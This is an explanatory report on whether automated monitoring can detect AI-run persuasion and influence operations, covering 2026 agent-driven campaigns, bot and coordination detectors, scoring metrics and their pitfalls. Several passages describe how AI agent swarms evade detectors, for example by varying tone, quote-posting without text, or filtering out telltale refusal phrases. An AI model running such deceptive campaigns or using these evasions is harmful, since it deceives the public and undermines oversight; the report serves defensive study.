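# Can Automated Monitoring Detect AI Persuasion and Manipulation at Population Scale?

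## What has to be detected, and how detectors are scored

Automated monitoring of online influence uses software to read accounts, posts or conversations in bulk and flag those that look like covert or manipulative attempts to shape opinion. Social media companies, AI companies, commercial investigators, academics and governments all run such software. It is meant to detect manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape opinion that usually hide who is behind them. It is not meant to flag all persuasion, which is any communication that changes what someone believes or does, because persuasion is an ordinary part of politics and advertising and much of it is honest.

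Detection has become more pressing because language models can now do much of the work of an influence campaign. In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. According to a wire report on the investigation, published in The Express Tribune as *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used freely available Chinese AI models to build agents, which are programs that carry out online tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. The campaigns were still relatively crude, but US officials and researchers called this one of the first known cases in which agents running on Chinese models handled nearly all of an influence campaign.

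In the Iranian campaign, accounts with nearly 80,000 followers posed as ordinary Americans, posted memes critical of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. These accounts were probably the network that Meta had announced three weeks earlier. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) counts four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts in that network, and Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports about 79,400 followers for the Instagram accounts. If the two networks are the same, a few dozen accounts drew all of the campaign's followers.

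One of the Israeli cases is harder to classify. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), which summarises the investigation, reports that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders used to work for the spyware maker NSO Group, ran roughly 1,000 fake accounts with agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of an Israeli election. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to the agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational and the agents had little success in boosting engagement. He denied that this was a campaign, saying "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

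### Four targets

A program watching for these campaigns could have looked for machine-written text, fake accounts, coordinated accounts, or manipulative messages. These can occur separately, but news coverage tends to treat them as one because they mostly occurred together in the September cases. A detector, also called a classifier, is a program that scores an item and flags it if the score is above some threshold. It normally looks for only one of the four.

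The first possible target for detection is machine-written text. Someone who struggles with the language of the country they live in might use an AI tool to draft a post about a local school closure, then publish it under their own name and say that they had help. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) note that tools of this kind might broaden civic engagement if they are used with clear disclosure and no impersonation. A detector would correctly flag the post as machine-written, but the flag would be useless for judging the post's influence.

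By Sellek's figures, about 9,000 of the accounts in IntelEye's purchase were not operational. An idle account held by a buyer is still fake, but a detector has no text to test, no activity to compare with that of other accounts and no message to judge.

An example of coordination alone is a tenants' association whose members all post about a rent rise on the same evening. They are real people using their own accounts and words, and the posts come in a burst because somebody organised it. Schroeder and colleagues list distinguishing malicious coordination from this sort of grassroots activity among the field's hard problems.

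A politician with a verified account can mislead voters without AI-written text or amplification by a network. Schroeder and colleagues observe that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading or manipulative information. Account-based detectors won't flag such a post because nothing is wrong with the account.

Real operations often leave one kind of detector with nothing to detect. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by a commercial investigations firm, describes a wave of the Russian operation Doppelgänger in October 2026 in which more than 1,000 inauthentic accounts spread posts by quoting them without adding any text. Keyword searches miss these quote posts, and detectors of machine-written text have no text from those accounts to analyze. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters that operations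 of this type often build credibility and relationships first and introduce their messaging later, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. During the first phase, the accounts are fake and coordinated, but their posts may be harmless.

Sometimes the deception is about who is speaking. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a plausible research institute, with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear. The operation's posts got little reach. A reader who checked every sentence in such an institute's papers could still miss that the institute was a front.

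No single detector can therefore cover all AI persuasion and manipulation, and anyone who builds a monitoring system has to choose what to look for. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms concentrate on provenance and coordination rather than the content of speech, so that nobody has to decide what is true. Meta seems to take a similar approach. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) discusses AI-enabled influence operations in the chapter on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are independent. This approach leaves out people who manipulate under their own names, who are a large part of the problem according to Schroeder and colleagues' article.

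### AI swarms

An AI-run account is one whose posts and actions an AI model chooses with little human direction. Schroeder and colleagues use the term "malicious AI swarm" for something more specific than a large number of these. In their definition a swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory,
2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying its tone and content,
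3. adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to how people respond,
4. operates with minimal human oversight, and
5. can deploy across platforms.

Variation in tone and content weakens existing detectors the most. Older operations relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Detection of coordinated behaviour generally works by finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and that similarity shrinks if each agent writes in its own slang and posts at its own rhythm. Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made much the same point in The Jerusalem Post about the September cases, saying that agents add scale and can also look more like human users.

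It is less clear whether those cases were swarms in the full sense. The press accounts indicate that they involved little human oversight, several platforms and shared messaging, but give much less information about whether the agents had memory or adapted to their audience. Doppelgänger's October wave looks like the older type. More than 50 fake personas posted once each, in bursts timed to the second, and bulk-created accounts then amplified those posts. Monitoring in late 2026 therefore has to deal with both kinds at once, and success against one is weak evidence of success against the other.

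### Where monitoring can sit

What a detector can find also depends on who runs it, because each possible watcher holds different data.

The **social platform** has the widest view of behaviour. It holds the posts, timing and follower links of every account on its service, along with sign-up and login records that outsiders never get. It can also compare a new network with ones it has already removed. But it cannot see activity on other services. The Record reports on an Iranian operation that began on X in 2024 and reached Facebook and Instagram only in the summer of 2025. Until then, Meta had no accounts on its own services to examine. It found the operation late that year and removed about 300 accounts and pages. Schroeder and colleagues point out that platforms also have a reason not to search too hard for fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

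An **AI company** holds the prompts and drafts of operators who use its hosted model, and these often cover work that never appears in public. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) has sections on the internal reporting of both a Russian and an Iranian operation. A social platform would not find documents like these in its feed. But once the text leaves the AI company's service, the company has to follow it from outside, like anyone else. It also sees nothing when operators run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The September campaigns used freely available models, so prompt monitoring by a model's maker could not have caught that part of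 the work.

Monitoring can also run on the **user's own device**. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts highly likely to come from a swarm, let people hide or down-rank them, and briefly explain where a post came from. If the scoring happens locally, nobody else needs to learn what the user reads. Such a program could in principle monitor content across apps and in private conversations, which few other monitors can do. But it has access only to what reaches its user, so it can miss patterns that show up only across many accounts. According to Alethea, Doppelgänger's amplifier accounts together produced about 80 quote-posts a minute, but each posted only about once every 14 minutes. Someone who came across one of them would have seen a fairly human posting pace. Pooling reports from many devices would help, though a swarm could file false reports to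 clear its propaganda and smear its opponents.

**Outside researchers** can combine evidence that no single company holds. Alethea traced the network it investigated from posts on X through 16 throwaway link domains to three cloned news sites, and connected the same infrastructure to elections in the United States, Israel and France. But researchers depend on public data, which can disappear quickly. Alethea estimated that there were 150,000 or more quote-posts between 7 and 9 October. By 10 October, only about 38,000 were still visible on the original posts, because X had suspended the accounts behind the rest. Critics ask platforms to make such suspensions, but these also removed much of the evidence an independent team would need to check Alethea's work. Schroeder and colleagues want policymakers to encourage platforms to give independent researchers privacy-preserving access, so that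 research can keep up with new threats.

The **state** is best placed to identify who is responsible. US intelligence agencies, working with technology companies and researchers, traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns of 2026 to state-backed actors, which is hard to do from posts alone. Governments can also use legal powers to obtain records, but they do not hold the platforms' data by default. They are poorly placed to judge domestic manipulation because the people in office may be the ones doing it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials could use badly designed mandates against particular platforms.

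### How the scores work

Published results for detectors use half a dozen measures, and a detector can score very well on one and poorly on another. As a hypothetical example, suppose a platform runs a detector over 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine accounts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

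Recall is the share of real targets the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A moderator who works through the flagged accounts will find that more than five in six are innocent.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. In this example, F1 is about 0.26.

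Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is 95% here, but a program that never flags anything would score 99%. Published accuracy figures call for the same caution. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research from 2019 to 2024, cites work that reports detection accuracy above 98% on particular benchmarks and work in which up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models evaded detection. These figures need not conflict, because accuracy depends on the mix of accounts in the test, while the evasion rate covers only the bots.

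All of these numbers also depend on the threshold. Most detectors give each item a score, and someone decides how high the score must be for the item to be flagged. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually lowers recall too. Choosing the threshold is partly a value judgment. Xiong and colleagues note that missed targets let harm grow while false alarms erode users' trust, and no formula determines how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed target.

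AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores above a randomly chosen innocent item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If the detector in the table had only two scores, high and low, its AUC would be 0.925, which most readers would take for a strong result.

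An AUC of 0.925 can go with a precision of 15% because AUC doesn't depend on how common targets are. It is calculated by comparing one target with one innocent item at a time, so the relative sizes of the two groups don't affect it. Precision does depend on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are real targets. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were tested on 5,000 fake and 5,000 genuine accounts. It would flag 4,500 fake accounts and 250 genuine ones, so its precision would be about 95%, while its AUC would still be 0.925. On a real platform, targets may be far scarcer than one in a hundred, which would push the detector's precision below 15%.

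Average precision is more sensitive to this. Items are ranked from highest score to lowest, and average precision is the mean of the precision values at each real target, each calculated over the items down to that rank. With three targets at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average is 0.72. Random ranking gives roughly the base rate, which is 0.5 in a balanced test and 0.01 in the table's example. The two-score detector gets about 0.90 on the balanced set and 0.14 on the table's example. For rare targets, average precision is usually the more informative of the two summary figures, provided the test set has a realistic share of targets.

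None of these measures tracks whether anyone changed their mind. They also normally count every account equally, whether it has no followers or 50,000. Exposure can be very uneven. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Xiong and colleagues suggest weighting results by exposure and counting campaigns disrupted, which would be closer to what the public cares about. Neither would measure the effect on opinion, which DiResta treats as still an open question for AI-enabled campaigns.

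### Where the right answers come from

Filling in a table like the one above requires knowing which accounts are fake. This reference set, called the ground truth, comes from one of three sources, and each skews the scores differently.

Platform takedowns are the obvious source of labeled examples, since the platform has already investigated the accounts using private data. But a takedown set contains only what the platform caught. Meta found the Iranian network that spread from X partly through its links to Iranian activity it had already identified. This is a sensible way to investigate, but it skews the sample toward operations connected to known ones. A detector trained on such cases gets better at finding similar operations, and its measured recall applies only to the kind that gets caught. The "genuine" accounts in the comparison group are also just accounts that nobody has removed,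 and some may belong to undiscovered operations. If the detector correctly flags one of those, it is scored as a false alarm.

Researchers can instead ask people to label posts or accounts by hand. This works badly for machine authorship because people are easy to fool. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which readers rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans. Labelling manipulation is hard first because definitions differ. Among the definitions of misinformation that Xiong and colleagues collect, one covers any false and misleading information, while another covers only falsehoods that their makers did not intend to cause harm, which excludes deliberate lies meant to hurt someone. Two teams could therefore label the same posts carefully and get different results, and a detector would learn to reproduce the labels it was trained on. Labellers'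 politics presumably also affect how they label political posts.

The remaining option is for researchers to run a campaign of fake accounts themselves, so they know exactly which accounts are fake. Schroeder and colleagues recommend doing this in simulation, with AI agents inside a synthetic network that copies a platform's follower graph, posting rhythm and recommendation system. They say simulation may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave, because defenders cannot inspect how a hostile swarm makes decisions. The labels in a simulation are perfect, but its designers have to guess what a real campaign would look like, so a detector that catches every simulated swarm may still miss real ones. The simulated bystanders may also be easier to tell from the swarm's agents than real people are.

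Planting accounts on a live platform would be more realistic, but it would also deceive real users. IntelEye says it did roughly this, as a defensive test on real social media in the run-up to an election. The accounts and comments would look the same to a platform's detector whether or not that explanation is true.

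## Finding fake accounts and coordinated networks

Monitoring software can estimate how closely an individual account resembles known fakes, or it can look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Most published research on both approaches uses Twitter data, because Twitter gave researchers free access until 2023 and released the posts of many state-backed operations it had removed. The published detection scores are therefore mostly for operations from before ChatGPT.

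### Scoring a single account

Botometer is the best-known public bot detector. It scores how closely a Twitter account resembles the bots it was trained on. A bot in this literature is an account that software controls at least in part. Researchers released Botometer in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot, and it had answered over a million requests by the time the paper *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) described it.

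*Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) explains how the later versions calculate this score. The program first turns the account into more than 1,200 numbers, called features. Some come from the profile, such as the number of followers. Others describe timing (how much the gap between tweets varies), the network of people the account retweets and mentions, and language (how often it uses adjectives, or how positive its posts sound).

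The features then go to a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the account follows twenty times as many people as follow it, and ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". The program learns the questions from already labeled accounts. If 83 of the 100 trees vote "bot", the raw score is 0.83, and a final step adjusts it so it can be read as a probability.

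Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found that different features identify different kinds of bots. Adjective use helped to pick out traditional spam bots, while the ratio of accounts followed to followers picked out fake followers that people buy in bulk. Their 2020 version therefore has a separate forest for each kind of bot, plus a general one for recognising humans, and takes its score from whichever forest is most confident.

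This version reached an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation, where researchers split the labelled accounts into parts, train on all but one part and test on the one left out. The test accounts therefore come from the same collections as the training accounts. When the team tested on whole collections kept out of training, the new version found 84% of the bots on average, up from 42% for the old one. Its precision was 64%, so more than a third of the accounts it flagged were human. Most of these collections had roughly as many bots as humans. Bots make up a far smaller share of accounts on real platforms, which would lower the precision.

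*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) explains why scores drop like this. On one of the most widely used datasets, a rule that labeled accounts human if they had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", and bots otherwise, was right 98% of the time, almost exactly matching the best neural networks. The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so all of them had used the word, and a classifier trained on this data could score 98% without learning anything about bots.

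Other collections had similar flaws. In one, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, within five points of the best published result. Its creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account as human. In another, an account's creation date was a strong predictor of its label, probably because the creators had set traps for active spammers over about eight months and Twitter tends to remove spammers quickly.

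Combining collections did not solve the problem. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on nine of ten collections and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each collection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5. For six of the ten collections, it was between 0.52 and 0.57. The three best results, 0.77 to 0.84, were for collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. These forests probably used far fewer features than Botometer does, so the full tool might do better, but Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also saw large drops with all their features.

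The errors also affected published research, because social scientists used Botometer to count bots in political debates. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They defined social bots as automated accounts that malicious actors run to sway opinion. Botometer's target is broader, so they would count a harmless automated account as an error even if Botometer had correctly flagged it as automated. Even so, their result suggests that these studies measured very little of what they set out to measure.

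*Social Bots* (2023), a guide to the field, still recommends Botometer as one of the best ready-made options, but says the most accurate approach is to label a batch of accounts from the setting under study and train a new classifier on them. This is practical for research on a past election but much harder for someone monitoring a campaign that started last week, who would have to find a good number of its accounts by hand before training a classifier to find the rest.

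### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of Twitter bots that wrote with a language model, which the researchers found because its operator was careless. ChatGPT answered forbidden requests with a stock refusal in which it called itself an AI language model, and a bot that posts whatever the model returns will sometimes post that refusal. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" over nearly seven months and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

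In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 appeared to be people quoting or joking about ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to at least one of the three, and named the network fox8 after one of the sites. The network mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and its accounts followed, replied to and retweeted each other.

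Botometer caught almost none of these accounts when the cutoff was set at the midpoint of its scale, which is unsurprising because it was trained before ChatGPT existed. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily tell what the accounts were when looking at them one at a time. The accounts posted selfies taken from other sites and mixed original posts, replies and retweets in believable proportions, and most were more than seven years old.

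They then tried OpenAI's detector of machine-written text, averaging its scores over each account's tweets. On a test set of 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 humans, the best threshold gave an F1 of 0.84. The same threshold flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 accounts drawn from a random sample of tweets. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had scored high because they had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the word "amen" alone was enough to exceed the threshold.

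The search for refusals that exposed fox8 is unlikely to work on a competent operator, who can remove them with a keyword filter or use a model that refuses less. Because the search would have missed more careful networks, fox8 may be unrepresentative of AI-driven networks.

### Behaviour change as a signal

Most bot detectors look for accounts that resemble known bots. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much an account's habits change over time. People vary somewhat from day to day, while a simple script repeats itself and an account that changes hands may suddenly behave like a different person.

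The method represents an account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for pauses. A second string records what the posts contain, such as links, hashtags or images. In the version that did best on influence operations, the program splits the strings into sessions wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour. It then calculates a distance between each session and the next, from 0 for the same pattern to 1 for nothing in common, and sorts the distances into ten bins for actions and ten for content. The resulting 20 numbers represent the account, and the classifier labels a new account based on the labelled accounts with the most similar numbers.

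Human accounts in different collections had similar profiles, with most distances between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots tended to change either very little or a great deal. As a bot detector, the method scored an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer, which needs over 1,000 features. On 32 influence operations that Twitter had removed, it averaged 0.88, while three existing methods averaged 0.53 (looking for shared retweets), 0.56 (shared hashtags) and 0.76 (synchronised activity).

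The comparison on influence operations favours the new method, because it learned from labelled accounts while the three older methods work without labels. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested it by leaving out one account at a time, so it had already seen the rest of that account's campaign. They found that patterns of change are similar within a campaign but differ between campaigns, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new one. Its main contribution is a signal that doesn't depend on language or topic and can be represented by the same 20 numbers for both bots and coordinated accounts. Almost all of the data predates current AI agents, which leaves open whether accounts run by them change more or less than people do.

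### How coordination detection works

Each fox8 account could pass for human on its own, but independent users would be unlikely to converge on the same three obscure websites. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure, and most of the later detectors build on it.

The analyst first chooses a trace, a recorded behaviour that members of an operation might have in common, such as the links they share, the posts they repost, their wording, the order of their hashtags, or when they post. This choice is a guess about how the operation works. An analyst who looks only at links will miss a network whose accounts just repost each other.

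As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst collects the links that 1,000 accounts posted in a week. Five of the accounts shared the following, where 1 means that the account posted the link:

| Account | National news story | Article P | Article Q | Recipe page | Football page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
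| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accounts sharing it, out of 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each account's row is its vector. Analysts usually drop accounts with very little activity, since a match between two accounts that each posted one link is almost no evidence of coordination. Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten retweets in one study and five tweets with images in another. Here the minimum is two links, so all five accounts stay.

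Next, the program computes the similarity of every pair of accounts, usually with cosine similarity. For a table of ones and zeros, this is the number of links two accounts have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. B shared two links, C shared four, and they have two in common, so their similarity is 2 ÷ √(2 × 4), or 0.71. Dividing by the totals adjusts for how active the accounts are, because an account that posts hundreds of links will overlap with many others by chance.

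C and E also have two links in common, and their similarity is also 0.71. But one of their links is the national news story, which half of all the accounts shared. To correct for popularity, the program multiplies each entry by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link. With base-10 logarithms, the news story gets a weight of log(1,000 ÷ 500), or 0.30, and each of the rare pages gets log(1,000 ÷ 10), or 2. This weighting is called TF-IDF. The program then recomputes the cosine similarities with the weighted vectors:

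| Pair | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| A and C | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| B and C | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| C and E | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| D and E | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| A and D, A and E | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| C and D | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| B and D, B and E | 0 | 0 |

The similarity of D and E almost disappears, because they had only the news story in common. The analyst then keeps only the ties strong enough that coincidence is unlikely. A cutoff of 0.7 leaves only the ties among A, B and C. The last step groups accounts connected by the remaining ties, which gives one cluster of three. With a cutoff of 0.5, the cluster would also include E, a football fan who happened to read the same match report as C.

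Studies set the cutoff differently. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of ties in their study of retweets and the strongest 1% in their study of images. For future work, they suggested the more principled method of repeatedly shuffling who shared what at random and keeping only ties stronger than the shuffled data would plausibly produce.

The researchers applied the retweet version to 11,669 accounts that had discussed the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group targeted by Russian-linked disinformation. The coordinated groups they found included one that amplified messages against the White Helmets and one that amplified messages in their favour. In three other case studies where the researchers had Botometer-style bot scores, coordinated accounts were more likely than others to score high, but in two of the three, most of them scored as human. A monitor relying on bot scores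 would have missed most of the coordinated accounts in those two cases.

### Results on past campaigns

Most early coordination studies had no list of confirmed operators to check their clusters against. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, used Twitter's archive of removed operations from six countries or groups of countries, along with ordinary users who had posted the same hashtags in the same periods. With the settings from earlier papers, the standard practice of keeping only the strongest ties between accounts was close to guessing, with an average AUC of 0.47 to 0.61 depending on the trace. Choosing better cutoffs raised the range to 0.52 to 0.72.

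According to Luceri and colleagues, members of an operation tend to be moderately similar to many other accounts, whereas two ordinary users can be extremely similar to each other and to nobody else. They therefore scored each account by how well connected it is in the whole similarity network, giving more weight to ties with accounts that are themselves well connected. They also merged five traces, linking two accounts if they matched on any of them. This helps because operations behave differently. Rapid retweeting connected 71% of the Cuban operation's accounts but only 11% of those in the operation from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, while the merged network covered at least 84% of the accounts in every operation. The method needs no labelled accounts and averaged an AUC of about 0.83.

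A trained model does better when labels are available. Luceri and colleagues summarised each account's position in the merged network as 128 numbers and trained a random forest on them. Its average AUC was 0.94 and its precision was 0.96, but the test accounts came from the same operations as the training accounts. In a harder test, they trained on accounts active up to a given year and tested on accounts that joined an operation later. Precision was nearly perfect, and F1 exceeded 0.70 once the training data reached 2017. The later accounts could still belong to continuing operations by the same states, so this is stronger evidence that the model can recognise new accounts in a known operation than that it can recognise new campaigns.

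*IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) added the content of the posts. Its system represents each account's posts and number of ties as numbers, and learns how much weight to give each. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each account's numbers using those of the accounts it is tied to, so an account tied to suspicious accounts comes to look more suspicious. The paper reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for operation accounts and ordinary accounts. On a random split of accounts from six national datasets, IOHunter averaged 96, compared with 88 for the random forest of Luceri and colleagues.

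They also trained IOHunter on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth. The average macro-F1 fell to about 79, with a range from 91 for Venezuela to 58 for China. The Chinese result is worse than it looks because only 3.3% of the accounts in that dataset belonged to the operation, and ordinary accounts are easy to classify correctly when they are so common. At that ratio, a macro-F1 of 58 means the F1 for the operation's accounts was at most about 27. Giving the model labels for 0.1% of the Chinese training accounts raised the macro-F1 to 65, so a few confirmed examples from a new campaign help, but not enough to make the tool reliable there.

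An earlier test of the same question had much more encouraging results, but its task was probably easier. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023), in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, trained models on operations from two of Russia, China and Iran and tested them on the third. They removed the web domains most typical of particular operations to make the models learn more general signs of coordination. One of their graph neural networks reached F1 scores of 0.92 on the Russian operation, 0.94 on the Chinese one and 0.87 on the Iranian one. But operation accounts made up about half of their data, and many of the ordinary accounts were journalists, media outlets and academics. IOHunter had to distinguish covert operators from other anonymous users arguing under the same hashtag, which is probably harder than distinguishing them from journalists. *On the Detection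 of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) also reports that performance fell on unseen campaigns and on legitimate communities.

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) came closest to realistic conditions. Its method is designed for an analyst who has only the posts collected on a trending topic and basic profile data, and who doesn't know whether a campaign exists or who is behind it. The method uses weak signs of inauthenticity, called flags, such as a recent creation date or repetitive posting, and narratives, which are the claims or positions that posts promote. Many ordinary users have a given flag or promote a given narrative, so the method looks for small groups in which unusual rates of both occur together.

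It does this with a Bayesian model, which starts from rough prior beliefs and updates them with the data. The model assumes one very large cluster of ordinary accounts, with close to average rates of every flag and narrative, and a few small clusters whose rates may be much higher. It then estimates the rates and the probability that each account belongs to each cluster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 0.1% of accounts belong to an operation. Of these, 60% have a certain flag and 50% promote a certain narrative, compared with 5% and 2% of ordinary accounts. An account with both features has odds of about 0.001 × 12 × 25 of belonging to the operation, which is a probability of 23%. If it also has a flag that is ten times as common in the operation, the probability rises to 75%.

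Smith and colleagues tested the method on five operations from three countries, across four Twitter topics. In each topic, the operations' accounts made up much less than 1% of the total. Average precision was 76 to 580 times that of a naive baseline and close to that of a benchmark trained on labels. The journal version (2025) reports that the method also did much better than two existing detectors that work without labels. Average precision may still be low in absolute terms. If the baseline is random ranking, then at a base rate of 0.1% a 76-fold improvement yields an average precision of only 0.076. Smith and colleagues present the method as a way to shorten the list of accounts people have to inspect, which is a reasonable use at that level of precision. They chose test topics on which they knew operations had been active.

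| Method | Labels | Tested on campaigns not in training? | Operation accounts as share of total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luceri and colleagues, trained model | Twitter removals; users of the same hashtags | No, but tested on later recruits | About 1–39% | AUC 0.94 |
| Minici and colleagues | Twitter removals; users on similar topics | Yes, one country at a time | 2–38% | Macro-F1 96 on known countries, 58–91 on new ones |
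| Gabriel and colleagues | Twitter removals; journalists, academics and others | Yes, one state at a time | About half | F1 0.87–0.94 |
| Smith and colleagues | None in training; known operations for scoring | Yes, since it has no training campaigns | Far below 1% | 76–580 times a naive baseline |
| Ariyarathne and colleagues | Twitter removals; users on similar topics | No | Half | Mean F1 0.88 |

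None of these rows combines a new campaign, a realistic share of targets and a high absolute score. There is good published evidence that software can find more members of an operation once investigators have identified some of them, but much weaker evidence that it can find an operation nobody has noticed.

The comparison data may also make some of the scores too high, much as the word "earthquake" did for bot detectors. Twitter released every tweet the removed accounts had posted, but the comparison group used by Luceri and colleagues includes at most 100 tweets per ordinary user. An account with a longer record has more chances to match others, so a detector could partly be measuring how much data each account has. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups might differ in activity for reasons unrelated to the operations.

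Something similar probably happened when Ariyarathne and colleagues tested coordination methods on fox8. Looking for shared retweets or synchronised activity gave an F1 of 0.99, while Botometer had near-zero recall on the same bots. Part of this gap must be real, because the bots did amplify each other. But the human accounts in the test set tweeted years before the bots did, so they could not have retweeted the bots' posts or been active when they were. The same two methods did much worse on the 32 state-backed operations, where the ordinary users were active in the same periods as the operations.

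### Ordinary groups that look coordinated

Even a detector that found every coordinated group would return many that deceive nobody. Pacheco and colleagues state that their method can't establish the intent or authenticity of the accounts it finds. For example, the largest group they found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts posting the same sequences of hashtags. The posts came from Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated and their posting pattern looks like a botnet's, but their owners were presumably taking part in a protest.

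Activists often organise in ways that these methods pick up, for example by sending supporters a suggested text, a hashtag and a time to post. Fans of a singer repost the same few accounts within seconds of an announcement, and many do it every day, which gives them very similar vectors. The popularity correction doesn't help much in either case, because a small movement's posts are rare in the data as a whole, which makes the ties look improbable.

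News aggregators can also look like coordinated networks. Accounts that automatically post new articles from the same outlets will share the same links in the same order, within minutes of each other, and may use the headlines as their text. Because their links, wording and timing can all match, requiring a match on several traces would not filter them out. Sharing buttons on news sites cause a milder version of this problem by filling in the same text for everyone who clicks.

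*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coordinated behaviour, meaning unusually similar activity across accounts, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which also requires deception. The paper applies only the first label to its data on the 2019 British general election, which cover about 1.2 million users, because the data could not show whether the accounts were authentic. It also notes that memes and viral trends lead people who have never communicated with each other to act alike, so a cluster of similar accounts may not be evidence of coordination in the ordinary sense.

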